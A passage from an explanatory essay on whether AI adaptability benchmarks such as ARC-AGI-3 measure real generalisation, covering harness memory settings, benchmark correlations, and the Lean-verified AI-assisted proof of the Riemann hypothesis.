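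Outsiders can run weaker tests. They can keep a game's rules but change its appearance, for example by describing the board in words, and see how much the score falls. They can also look at a model's first moves when a new mechanic appears. A model that is learning the rule should make a few informative moves first, so one that acts correctly before it has any evidence must already have had the rule. GPT-5.5 similarly relied on rules it already had, but the wrong ones, when it applied the rules of Breakout to ls20.

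According to Faisal, ARC Prize hopes to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, and its scores will offer another clue. A sharp drop from ARC-AGI-3 would suggest that models had become skilled at the older test's format. But ARC Prize designs each version to be hard for current AI, so scores would probably start low even if earlier models had learned to adapt very well.

### When practice teaches adaptation

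Suppose a developer did train a model on a million imitation games, and the model quickly learned a game unlike any of them. It would be odd to dismiss this as mere preparation. Someone who has played fifty card games learns the next one faster, partly because they know what to look for. We count that as being good at learning games, even though it took practice. Likewise, if enough varied practice enables a system to cope with new rules, the practice has made it adaptable.

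Whether this reply works depends on how the new rule relates to the practised ones. In the invented format with 50 operations, a model that has practised every three-step rule can succeed by recognising the rule. A model that has practised only 0.3% of the five-step rules cannot have seen most of those in a test, so if it still solves nearly all of them, it has learned to combine familiar operations in new ways, which is real generalisation. That ability may still fail if a puzzle needs an operation that is not among the 50. A model that can work out the missing operation from a few examples has the adaptability that Chollet wanted to measure.

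The same distinction appears in his formula. In the earlier Sudoku example, if practice on other variants taught the forgetful system to learn each rule on first reading, its score on the arrow puzzles would rise from 0.09 to 0.29. If the practice had instead included puzzles so similar that the system already held 350 of the 400 bits that had been new, the developer-aware generalisation difficulty would fall to 50/1,400. The score would then fall to about 0.04, although the system would solve the arrow puzzles just as well.

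The experiments closest to this question had mixed results. In *Simulation to Rules*, a model that had practised on FrozenLake variants was still weak where the mechanics were entirely new. Mathew and colleagues found that learning one rule first could either help or hinder an agent in learning the next. Their agents were tiny, and a large model with far more varied practice might do better, but neither study supports the assumption that practice with many rules automatically makes a system good at learning new ones.

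Chollet and colleagues draw too sharp a contrast when they hold that AI reasoning is still tied to what a model knows and human reasoning is not. People's ability to adapt also depends on what they know. The bridge experts, for example, lost some of their advantage when the rules were altered. But if a model adapts well only in domains where its developers have supplied plenty of practice, the reply succeeds only for those domains. A user with an unusual task would still have to find out whether the model could learn it.

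Premise 4 is therefore true of a particular test only for a while. ARC-AGI-3 measured adaptability better in March 2026, when few developers could have practised its format much, than it did by December. To keep measuring adaptability, testers have to change the format as well as the tasks, and do so faster than developers can prepare.

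## The objection that adaptability tests measure something narrow

Even a test that no developer has trained for may measure only a small part of adaptability. Some critics who call the ARC tests narrow think the games mainly test a model's memory, or that coloured grids leave out most of what people have to adapt to. Others doubt that a correct answer shows a model has learned the rule, or that its scores predict how it will do on anything else.

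### Memory between moves

The best evidence for the complaint about memory is the July 2026 experiment in which OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% by changing two settings. In the standard harness, each turn works like this:

1. The model receives the latest frame and a record of the game so far.
2. It reasons in private, then replies with a move and a brief note.
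3. The harness adds the move and the note to the record and discards the private reasoning.
4. If the record is longer than 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest messages.

OpenAI replaced step 3 with "retained reasoning", which keeps the private reasoning in the record. It replaced step 4 with "compaction", which summarises a long record and continues from the summary.

Suppose a model works out on move 5 that one key turns a container, and plans to fill in a pattern from the top. In the standard harness, on move 6 it can see which key it pressed and what it noted down, but not the plan. A frame has 4,096 cells, so 175,000 characters hold at most about 42 frames, and by move 60 the model can no longer see move 5. With OpenAI's settings, it would still have the plan on move 6, and on move 60 it might have a summary of what the key does.

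GPT-5.6 Sol also thought for less time before each move and produced about a sixth as many output tokens. This fits OpenAI's explanation that the model had been working out the game from scratch on every turn. OpenAI reported scores only for the two settings together, so we don't know how much each contributed.

According to OpenAI, ARC Prize uses a generic harness because a simple set-up makes a model's shortcomings easier to see and comparisons fairer. If every company supplied its own software, a higher score might reflect better engineering around a weaker model. In response to the experiment, Chollet ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He allowed general-purpose settings that are available to every customer, provided that testers report the settings and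 the cost, but acknowledged that comparisons between companies could become less equal.

This distinction is reasonable, because retained reasoning gives a model no information about the games that it hasn't worked out for itself. But The Decoder also makes an unsound comparison between Sol's 38.3% and the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Sol's score is for the public games, while Opus 5's is apparently for the harder semi-private ones, on which Sol's official score was 7.8%.

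The same dispute arose again in September, when GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points higher with the Provider Adapter, which uses both settings, than with the standard harness. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credited the harness. The choice of harness explains that gap, but not why OpenAI's best score with the standard harness had risen from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months.

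Whether memory belongs to adaptability depends partly on what kind of memory we mean. Haznitrama and colleagues separate holding information in mind from using it, and tested both with a game in which the player opens boxes one at a time to find hidden tokens. Each token reappears in a box that has not yet held it, so a good player remembers which boxes to avoid. People scored 0.900 from memory and 0.981 when they could see their earlier moves, so they mostly had trouble remembering. The models could always see their earlier moves, and mostly had trouble using the information in front of them. Several scored close to zero on the hardest version with images, and GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information.

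Memory is part of adaptability for someone choosing an AI system to learn a new job, and a fair test for that purpose would use the settings customers get. But a harness that throws away the model's reasoning confounds a test of whether the model can infer a rule. Reporting both scores, as ARC Prize now does, serves both purposes.

Neither harness tests whether a model still knows the rules a week later. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new information over the long term. They regard keeping a very long record of a conversation as a workaround that hides this weakness and becomes impractical when a task takes days or weeks.

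### What the games leave out

The games in ARC-AGI-3 involve no language, specialist knowledge or social customs, but new rules at work often involve all three. Someone who joins a firm has to read its procedures, fit them to what they already know about the trade, and find out which ones their colleagues actually follow.

ARC Prize leaves these things out so that knowledge cannot substitute for learning. If a game required English or accountancy, one model might beat another because it had read more, and readers could not tell this from the score.

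Because of ARC Prize's choice, the test can barely detect trouble that arises when expertise conflicts with a new rule. Accountants who misapplied a new tax law, for example, were hampered by their knowledge of the old one. The games sometimes create a similar conflict by accident, as when GPT-5.5 mistook one for Breakout, but the designers try to prevent this. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can learn simple rules from scratch, but much weaker evidence that it can revise professional knowledge.

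The score also counts only moves, so the large saving in tokens in OpenAI's experiment did not in itself raise Sol's score. ARC Prize addresses this by plotting cost per task against score on its *Leaderboard*. Astra's better result, from the run with the Provider Adapter, cost ARC Prize about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the run with the standard harness.

But cost is only a rough guide to speed. The games don't change until the player acts, so they don't test whether a model would adapt in time if the situation kept changing while it was working out what to do.

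### Using a rule in more than one way

A person who understands the rule "keep the largest shape" can produce a correct grid, and can also state the rule, recognise a wrong example and correct it. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested whether models can do the same. The name alludes to "Potemkin understanding", a term for success on test questions without the understanding that such success would indicate in a person. Each model saw a puzzle's usual examples and then attempted five tasks, each in a separate conversation.

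| Task | What the model must do | Invented example for "keep the largest shape" |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Write a program that applies the rule to any suitable grid | Find all the shapes and delete all but the largest |
| Classification | Judge whether each of five new pairs follows the rule | Reject a pair whose output keeps a smaller shape |
| Constrained generation | Invent a new pair that follows the rule | Draw a square and a dot, then the square alone |
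| Editing | Repair a faulty pair without changing too much of it | Replace the wrong shape in the output |
| Inversion | Find an input that would give a certain output | For a lone cross, draw the cross and a dot |

Five models attempted the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 50 new puzzles that the researchers made by hand. The "expected" column multiplies a model's success rates on the five tasks to show how often it would pass all five if success on each task were independent of the others.

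| Model | Correct output, public | All five tasks, public | Expected, public | Correct output, new | All five tasks, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 40.0% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 30.2% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 34.0% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 8.1% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 20.1% | 17% | 2% |

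The usual score does not capture some differences between models. Gemini and Claude produced the correct output about equally often on the public puzzles, but the share of puzzles on which Gemini passed all five tasks was 20.6 percentage points higher than Claude's. Kimi had the lowest usual score but passed all five tasks as often as Claude.

The large drop from one column to the next is less informative, because passing five tasks is harder than passing one. A model that succeeds 85% of the time on each of five independent tasks passes all five only 44% of the time. Beger and colleagues therefore retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every task. Asking one question of each kind exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, and asking five questions of a single kind did so in 20.2%. So most of these failures were ordinary unreliability, which repeating one kind of question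 would also have revealed. Without the constrained-generation task, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%, so the advantage of asking in different ways almost disappeared.

Beger and colleagues also examined cases where a model had written a correct program for the rule. On the public puzzles, the outputs of these programs matched only 21.1% of the wrong answers that the same model gave in three of the other tasks. They take this as evidence that models contradict rules they have correctly stated. But a correct program's output should differ from a wrong answer, so the low figure mostly confirms that the programs were correct.

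The models' error rate after writing a correct program is a more useful measure. In those three tasks, by the researchers' counts, it was about 9% on the public puzzles and about 24% on the new ones. So the models sometimes failed to apply a rule they had stated, and did so more often on unfamiliar puzzles, but much less often than the scores of 1% to 8% suggest.

The models also generally ran at low reasoning settings. Claude's score on all five tasks fell from 37.6% to 21.8% when it had no thinking budget, so longer reasoning would probably have helped the others too. We don't know how people would do on the five tasks, because the researchers checked only that at least one colleague could produce the correct output for each new puzzle.

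*PotARCin* gives good reason to doubt that a single correct grid proves a model has learned a rule. This objection applies less to ARC-AGI-3, where a player has to use the same mechanics in many positions and combine them on later levels. Still, a player can finish a game without being able to state its rules. Opus 4.7, for example, finished a level with a false theory of the rules.

### Stability and revision

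In November 2026, Kim and Kim's *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* proposed a standard for evidence of adaptive reasoning. A system's behaviour should change in the right way when a tester changes something relevant, and stay the same when the change is irrelevant.

In a game where a blue key opens a door, the tester might move the door or recolour both objects. A player who has learned the rule should still fetch the key. If the tester instead makes the door open only after the player presses a switch, the player should stop relying on the key alone.

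Each half of the standard excludes a different kind of false success. A player who always fetches the key passes every test of stability. A player who keeps trying things at random will often seem to respond when a rule changes. Averaging the two results would give both players some credit, so Kim and Kim want testers to report the results separately.

Some earlier experiments already test both whether models ignore changes that don't matter and whether they adjust to changes that do. In *HardcoreLogic*, for example, models were hardly affected when letters replaced the digits in Minesweeper, but often failed to adjust when the numbers took on a new meaning. The "unpuzzles" of Malek and colleagues tested only whether models adjust, because the change in the numbers always mattered.

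To test how a system handles changes in the middle of a task, Kim and Kim suggest saving the history at one point and continuing it in several ways. In one continuation, the system receives evidence against its current theory, and in the others it receives confirming evidence, irrelevant information or nothing new. If it revises the relevant part of its theory only in the first case, it is probably responding to the evidence. Ye's study of agents with failing tools used a similar design.

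The number of attempts must be equal or at least known, because a system with enough guesses may find the new rule without learning anything from its failures. ARC-AGI-3's action score penalises wasted guesses, but it doesn't show what the player concluded from them.

The proposal has no results for current models, and it relies on testers to decide which changes are relevant. Recolouring a key, for example, may look irrelevant but make the key harder to see against the background. Kim and Kim recognise this problem and recommend several matched versions of each change. Their standard answers the complaint about depth better than adding more games would, because a model could pass many games in the same shallow way.

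### Fluid and crystallised intelligence

Even a thorough test of adaptability might be a poor guide to a model's other abilities. Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems without relying on earlier knowledge, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has built up. Working out the rule of an unfamiliar puzzle depends mostly on fluid intelligence, recalling a historical date depends on crystallised intelligence, and solving a hard mathematics problem usually requires both.

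Raven's Progressive Matrices is a standard test of fluid intelligence. It shows a 3 by 3 grid of patterns with the last one missing, and the person works out the missing pattern from how the others change along the rows and columns. In people, scores on such tests strongly predict scores on other mental tests. This is one reason to find the ARC tests interesting, since they are meant to measure the same ability.

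Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that the prediction carries over to AI. They define artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divide it into ten abilities taken from research on human intelligence. Each ability gets 10% of the total, because they do not know which abilities matter most in AI. One of the ten is "on-the-spot reasoning", their name for fluid reasoning. The parts of it that they relate to the ARC tests, finding rules and adapting when rules change, make up 5% of the total.

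Their results partly support the doubt. GPT-4 earned eight of the ten points for general knowledge and none for on-the-spot reasoning. GPT-5 earned all ten for mathematics, seven for on-the-spot reasoning and none for long-term memory storage. Very few people have such uneven abilities. One likely reason is that people who reason well tend to learn more from the same schooling, whereas a developer can give a model more knowledge just by training it on more text.

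Scores for a single ability can also depend heavily on the test's format. GPT-5 scored zero for adapting to changed rules, which Hendrycks and colleagues test with card sorting. But Haznitrama and colleagues found that it sorted cards about as well as people when it received them as text. In their version of Raven's test, people solved 81% of the items with pictures and about 44% of those with strings of symbols. Models did better with symbols than with pictures, and the best of them equalled or beat people on the symbol items.

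The same study is the most direct evidence on whether fluid reasoning predicts other abilities in AI. Scores on the picture version of Raven's test correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, but only at 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means two scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. This is what we would expect if the two puzzle tests measured an ability that the standard benchmarks miss. However, the 0.87 comes from six models and the 0.09 from at most ten, so the true value of the second correlation could easily be above 0.5. The two puzzle tests might also partly measure how well a model handles visual patterns.

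### When all the scores rise together

Larger studies generally find that models that do well on one benchmark do well on others. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, falling only to 0.68 when the two come from different fields. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) examined 19 models on five older benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. A single underlying dimension accounted for 90% of the variation between models, compared with the 40% to 60% that psychologists usually attribute to general intelligence in people.

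These figures partly reflect improvement in models over time. Suppose that three models from 2024 score 10, 20 and 30 on mathematics and 30, 20 and 10 on puzzles, while three from 2026 score 70, 80 and 90 on mathematics and 90, 80 and 70 on puzzles. Within each year, the best model at mathematics is the worst at puzzles. Across all six, the correlation is still 0.86, because the newer models are better at both.

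Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tried to remove this effect from 12 benchmarks, using the 96 model configurations that had scores on all of them. The main dimension accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared. After Zhu adjusted for release date, the share fell to 59.6%, but the margin of error was wide enough to include no fall. A strong common dimension therefore seems to remain among models of similar age. But the benchmarks covered subjects such as scientific coding, long documents and professional work, and did not include a test of hidden rules.

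If scores on hard mathematics and hidden-rule games rose and fell together among models released around the same time, the dispute would matter much less in practice. Either score would predict the other, so it would be wrong to say that success on hard problems shows little about adaptability. Researchers could use whichever test was cheaper or harder to train for. They could still disagree about what "generalisation" means, because two abilities can be correlated without being the same.

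The reliability of such a correlation would depend on its cause. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it makes a model better at all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. A task that no developer had prepared for would distinguish the two worlds, because good scores elsewhere would predict success on it only in the deep world.

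Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world. The main dimension captured about half the variation, and the second separated out models that were good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models were the clearest examples, and Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents. Epoch AI notes that the second dimension was only borderline significant. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which fits a single capability score to each model, also finds that the score predicts results well but cannot fully describe a model's abilities.

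A good way to tell the two worlds apart is to test models on an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark and see whether their scores follow the main dimension. ARC-AGI-3 came close to being such a benchmark when it appeared in March 2026. The leading models were already good at mathematics, and nearly all failed at the games, which looks more like the contingent world. But the harness caused some of those failures, and when every model scores below 1%, a test cannot show whether models that are better at mathematics are also better at the games. There is also a selection effect, because benchmarks on which leading models do badly attract the most attention.

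Adaptability tests would add little if their results correlated closely with those of existing benchmarks. If there were no correlation, the tests would be measuring something distinct, but their supporters would need other evidence that it mattered outside the games.

Researchers could look for that evidence with the method Zhu used to predict scores on benchmarks of professional work from scores on the remaining benchmarks. A simple average of the remaining scores explained 77% of the variation, and a three-dimensional summary explained 81%, although that advantage disappeared with another family of statistical methods. Researchers could try to predict how quickly models learn an unfamiliar company's procedures, first from scores on mathematics and general knowledge alone and then with ARC-AGI-3 scores added. If adding those scores improved the predictions among models of the same age,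 ARC-AGI-3 would be measuring something useful that the other benchmarks miss.

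## The case for measuring difficulty

People who favour testing systems on hard problems can argue that the hardest ones force a system beyond its training, even though the rules of mathematics stay fixed. If nobody has solved a problem, there is no solution to memorise. If able people have tried every method they know and failed, the solver may need an idea that nobody has written down. People also want these problems solved, which is a reason to measure progress on them whatever it shows about adaptability.

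The first step of this argument is too quick, because an open problem rules out remembering the answer, but a known method might still produce it. Nobody has ever multiplied most pairs of 40-digit numbers, for example, but anyone can find the product with pencil and paper. Problems that skilled people have worked on for decades are better evidence, because those people have already tried the known methods thoroughly.

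### Problems chosen in advance

A list of solved problems can also make a system look more capable than it is if the list leaves out the failures. In Epoch AI's test, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68 open Erdős problems. At that rate it would solve about 29 in every thousand, and someone who saw only those 29 would greatly overestimate its ability. Such selection is hard to rule out when companies publish results in bulk, as OpenAI did in October 2026 when it released 706 at once (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

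One remedy is to choose the problems beforehand and report every attempt. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems each in October, with 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts graded the anonymised answers, and wrong answers lost marks, which discouraged guessing. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems for $36. ProofCouncil, an academic team's harness that runs on Astra, solved nine for $1,888.

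A system built on Kimi K3, an open model released that summer, solved none of the ten problems. Reviewers generally thought it less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. First Proof concludes that open models are much further behind in research mathematics than the roughly four months Epoch AI had measured across general benchmarks. Ten problems and one open system are a small sample, but the result suggests that very hard problems can reveal differences that easier tests miss. But these problems all had known solutions of at most 12 pages, so they were much easier than famous open problems.

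Another remedy is to look at a problem that people had singled out before any AI could solve it. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this point about the Riemann hypothesis in a post quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. With earlier results, one could ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it, but the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance.

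### What Claude and Alpöge each contributed

The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Let ψ(x) be a weighted count of the primes and their powers up to x, in which each power of a prime p counts as ln p. The count is always roughly x, and the hypothesis is equivalent to a limit on the error:

|ψ(x) − x| ≤ C √x (ln x)², for some constant C and every x ≥ 2.

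At x = 1,000,000, for example, ψ(x) is about 999,587, so the error is about 413, while √x is 1,000. Checking any number of cases like this one by computer is not a proof, because a proof has to cover them all.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. In the note that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge calls the argument a descendant of one by the mathematician Stepanov. Stepanov's argument settles a related problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers, and it relies on repeated roots. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counting repeats. If one can build such a polynomial with a tenfold root at every point of interest, there are at most 100 of those points. A repeated root is one where the polynomial's derivative is also zero. Whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so the method doesn't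 carry over directly to the primes.

Alpöge had been combining two different ideas in a simplified setting, and steered the work towards a similar situation in the real problem. Those ideas led Alpöge and Claude to consider replacing the repeated roots with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested that the chain should have √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X, or 1,000 links when X is a million. Alpöge says there were tens of such surprises, and that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The note's timeline starts on 6 October, with an OpenAI announcement about a "Stepanov determinant", and ends 41 days later with a proof of a more general form of the hypothesis.

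This is one participant's account, and Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude. However, mathematicians don't usually give away credit for the most famous result in their field. If the account is right, Claude supplied steps that it could not have remembered from an existing solution, because there was none. But a mathematician with original ideas chose the setting in which those steps became possible. The proof is therefore much better evidence that Claude can invent within a promising approach than that it can find one alone.

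### How the proof was checked

Nobody could have confirmed the proof by reading it. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, gives its length as more than 250,000 pages, which would take 68 years at ten pages a day. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four criteria:

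1. **The statement is right.** Mathlib already contained the Riemann hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the wording.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers wrote a separate file that contains only the hypothesis and relies only on Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
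4. **The proof is valid.** Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

The third criterion is needed because a programmer could give the name "Riemann hypothesis" to a trivial statement such as 1 = 1. To meet the fourth, the volunteers used an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original could not interfere with the checkers. Two of the checkers also have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

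Other mathematicians repeated the work. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte, which rules out a doctored library. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that an independent checker found no errors in any of the 1,484,729 declarations behind them.

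So the result is correct, and the claim that AI helped solve a problem this difficult doesn't depend on anyone's reputation. A computer can check that each step follows from earlier ones, but it can't identify which steps contain a new idea.

### Whether the proof needed new mathematics

In a March 2026 interview quoted by Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao said people prize the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians were "pretty sure" that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Tao had also recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. If he is right about what a proof needs, anyone who proves the hypothesis will have produced something conceptually new, so difficulty does force invention.

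Alpöge's description fits Tao's second possibility, because the proof uses theta lifts to bring an argument about polynomials to the primes. But Tao's remark was a prediction, and mathematicians have to read the proof to see whether it came true. Williams thinks the proof is still too long and too rough for anyone to tell. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide in the style of ordinary number theory, with the help of several AI systems. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen numbered assumptions, none of which it proves outright.

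On 25 November a group at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of the proof that is about 76,000 lines long, some 220 times shorter than the first, and Rubinstein confirmed that it proves the same theorems. A proof that can be shortened so much in five days probably has a structure that the first version obscured, so the original length may not mean that Claude worked through a huge number of cases. A cautious reader might expect the proof to contain a new idea, but for now the evidence for one is mostly Alpöge's word.

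### Record curves from an old idea

Claude and Alpöge solved another open problem in August 2026, and this one apparently needed no new idea. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Number theorists want to find its rational solutions, where x and y are both fractions. For example, y² = x³ − 2 has the solution (3, 5). The tangent to the curve at that point meets it again at another solution, (129/100, 383/1000). Repeating such constructions gives infinitely many solutions.

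This curve has rank 1, because all its rational solutions come from one starting point. A curve of rank 2 needs two independent starting points, and so on. High ranks are extremely rare. In 2006, Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28, and the record rose only to 29 in the next eighteen years.

Epoch AI had listed the search for a curve of rank 30 as an open problem. In *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank*, Epoch AI said it hoped an AI would solve the problem with a useful new idea. Claude, working with Alpöge and the engineer Ava Howell, found curves of rank at least 30 and then at least 31. Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by AI.

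But as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on 19 November, the new record curves all come from a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006, which involves slicing a particular surface in the right way. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist prominent in the search, estimates that the searchers have since gone through about 10¹⁹ curves with AI's help. They have found three of rank at least 32. The mathematician Blair Butler, who helped find one of them, thinks a genuinely new idea is needed to show whether ranks have an upper limit. Lewis Combes, another of the finders, sees no hint that any person or computer has one.

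The curves show that solving an open problem doesn't always take a new concept. A problem can stay open because nobody has searched hard enough with an existing tool. The result still has value, since Li found several new surfaces that work as well as Elkies's. But we have to look at how a system solved a problem before treating the solution as evidence of invention.

Quanta Magazine presented the race as a sign of AI's current limits one day before Alpöge announced the Riemann proof. The timing doesn't refute the report, because the question about an upper limit remains open. But when humans haven't had an idea either, its absence is a limit on mathematics as a whole and is little evidence of a limit specific to AI.

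### The reply about coverage and checking

In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues, who designed the ARC tests, explained AI's success on hard problems without appealing to general adaptability. They argued that AI reasoning systems can reliably automate a kind of task if the training data covers the domain well enough and the task gives feedback that a program can verify. Their examples were the 2025 results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard, and at a world programming contest, where it solved every problem. They regarded such domains as broader than anything earlier language models could handle, but still narrow.

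The Riemann hypothesis meets both conditions about as well as any problem could. Mathematicians have written hundreds of papers and books about it, and Lean can check a proposed proof. Chollet and colleagues predicted that AI would produce new knowledge in well-covered fields, so the proof does not refute them on this point. It also gives no direct reason to expect AI to succeed in a field with little written work and no way to check answers.

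They also wrote that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" belonged to science fiction. That claim looks much less plausible after November, although whether it is true depends on how new the ideas in the proof turn out to be.

The weak point of the reply is the word "sufficient". If researchers decide that coverage was sufficient only after a system succeeds, no success could count against the reply. The mathematicians who worked on the Riemann hypothesis had read the same literature and had not found a proof, so whatever Claude added was not contained in the coverage alone. A fair test needs a domain that everyone agrees in advance is poorly covered.

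### The games as a test of the reply

ARC Prize built such a test itself. The private games of ARC-AGI-3 have unpublished rules, so training should cover them badly, but they give clear feedback because a player can see when a level ends. If models needed good coverage to succeed, they should have kept failing. In December 2025, ARC Prize expected the games to require new ideas.

By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%. Supporters of the reply can argue that developers supplied the coverage by training on imitation games, and nobody outside the companies can rule this out. But the particular rules were still unknown to the model, so "coverage" would then mean practice at exploring, guessing rules and testing them. A model that can apply such practice to rules it has never seen has much of the adaptability that supporters of the reply said it lacked. The competition system that Frieder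 describes supports the same conclusion, since it learned each game's rules only through its notes and files.

The games leave the second condition unchanged. In both mathematics and the games, the solver finds out clearly whether it has succeeded, so strong results on both can't show how a model would do where nobody can mark the answer. Williams raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky, who takes a far more dramatic view of the proof, also expects its methods to generalise to "anything you can definitely test". People on opposite sides of the argument can therefore agree that success carries over best to checkable tasks.

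### Training on one kind of problem

Researchers can test carry-over more directly by controlling what a model trains on. In *OMEGA* (2025), Sun, Hu and colleagues used programs to generate mathematics problems, so they could train a model on one kind and test it on another. Some test problems were more complex versions of the training problems, some required the model to combine skills it had learned separately, and some called for an unconventional approach.

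The domino puzzle illustrates the difference. Suppose a model trains by counting the ways to cover small boards with dominoes. A larger board would be a more complex problem of the same kind. A chessboard without two opposite corners would need an unconventional approach, because every attempted covering fails, while counting the squares of each colour shows at once that no covering exists.

Reinforcement learning clearly improved open models from Alibaba's Qwen series on the more complex problems. It helped much less on the combined problems and hardly at all on those that needed an unconventional approach. This supports ARC Prize's view that practice in a domain does not necessarily produce new ways of thinking, even within mathematics. It also agrees with O'Brien and colleagues' finding that their mathematics-trained model was worse than the general version at inferring altered arithmetic.

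But the models in *OMEGA* were small and at least a year and a half older than the Claude model behind the Riemann proof. The training was also narrow by design. Neither experiment shows what happens when a developer trains a very large model on many domains at once.

### A solved conjecture and a failed game

GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture but scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, these results seemed to show that skill at hard problems does not help a model adapt to new rules.

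The conjecture is about networks of points joined by lines, in which no single line is the only link between two parts. Under the conjecture, every such network has a collection of loops that together use each line exactly twice. The edges of a cube are an easy example, because each edge borders two square faces, so the outlines of the six faces use every edge twice. The same approach works for any such network that can be drawn on paper without crossings, and the difficult cases are those that can't.

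Some of the mismatch came from the standard harness's memory settings, and some came from comparing a best result with an average. A model needs to succeed only once to solve a conjecture, and may have failed at many others. The games score of 7.8% is an average over 55 games, equivalent to finishing about four of them at the human pace. If a model solved 8% of the famous conjectures it tried, people would call it brilliant. The failure was still striking, because ordinary people can finish these games and hardly anyone can prove such a theorem. But the two results don't show that the model was reliable at one task and hopeless at the other.

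The scores in ARC Prize's *Results* show how quickly things changed. For several of the newer models, the games score matches a run with the Provider Adapter.

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles | ARC-AGI-3 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 99.9% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
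| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.1% |

The best score on the standard harness, which allows a fairer comparison with July, had reached 81.2% by December. So most of the gap had closed within five months, even without better memory settings. The companies whose models were proving famous theorems also had the models that learned the games.

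Some models still do well on one test and badly on another. Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, scored almost as high as Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the grid puzzles and about 70 points lower on the games. A different harness might explain much of that gap but probably not all of it, since the choice of harness moved Gemini 4 Argon's score by 48 points. Both tests are meant to measure adaptability, so results can fail to carry over between tests with new rules as well as between tests of difficulty.

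### ARC-AGI-4 and invention

ARC Prize now links the two kinds of test more closely than it did a year ago. According to Faisal, it has said that the Riemann proof and OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow require the same abilities as its games: finding goals, planning, memory and exploration. It also holds that AI can work through open problems exhaustively once someone has formalised them, which leaves the formalising, and perhaps the choice of problem, to people.

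In September, ARC Prize had already acknowledged that its games, unlike most of the real world, have fixed mechanics and definite goals. It said it was looking for ways to evaluate open-ended innovation. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4 will test the "invention gap" with tasks that require a new idea rather than applying a known one.

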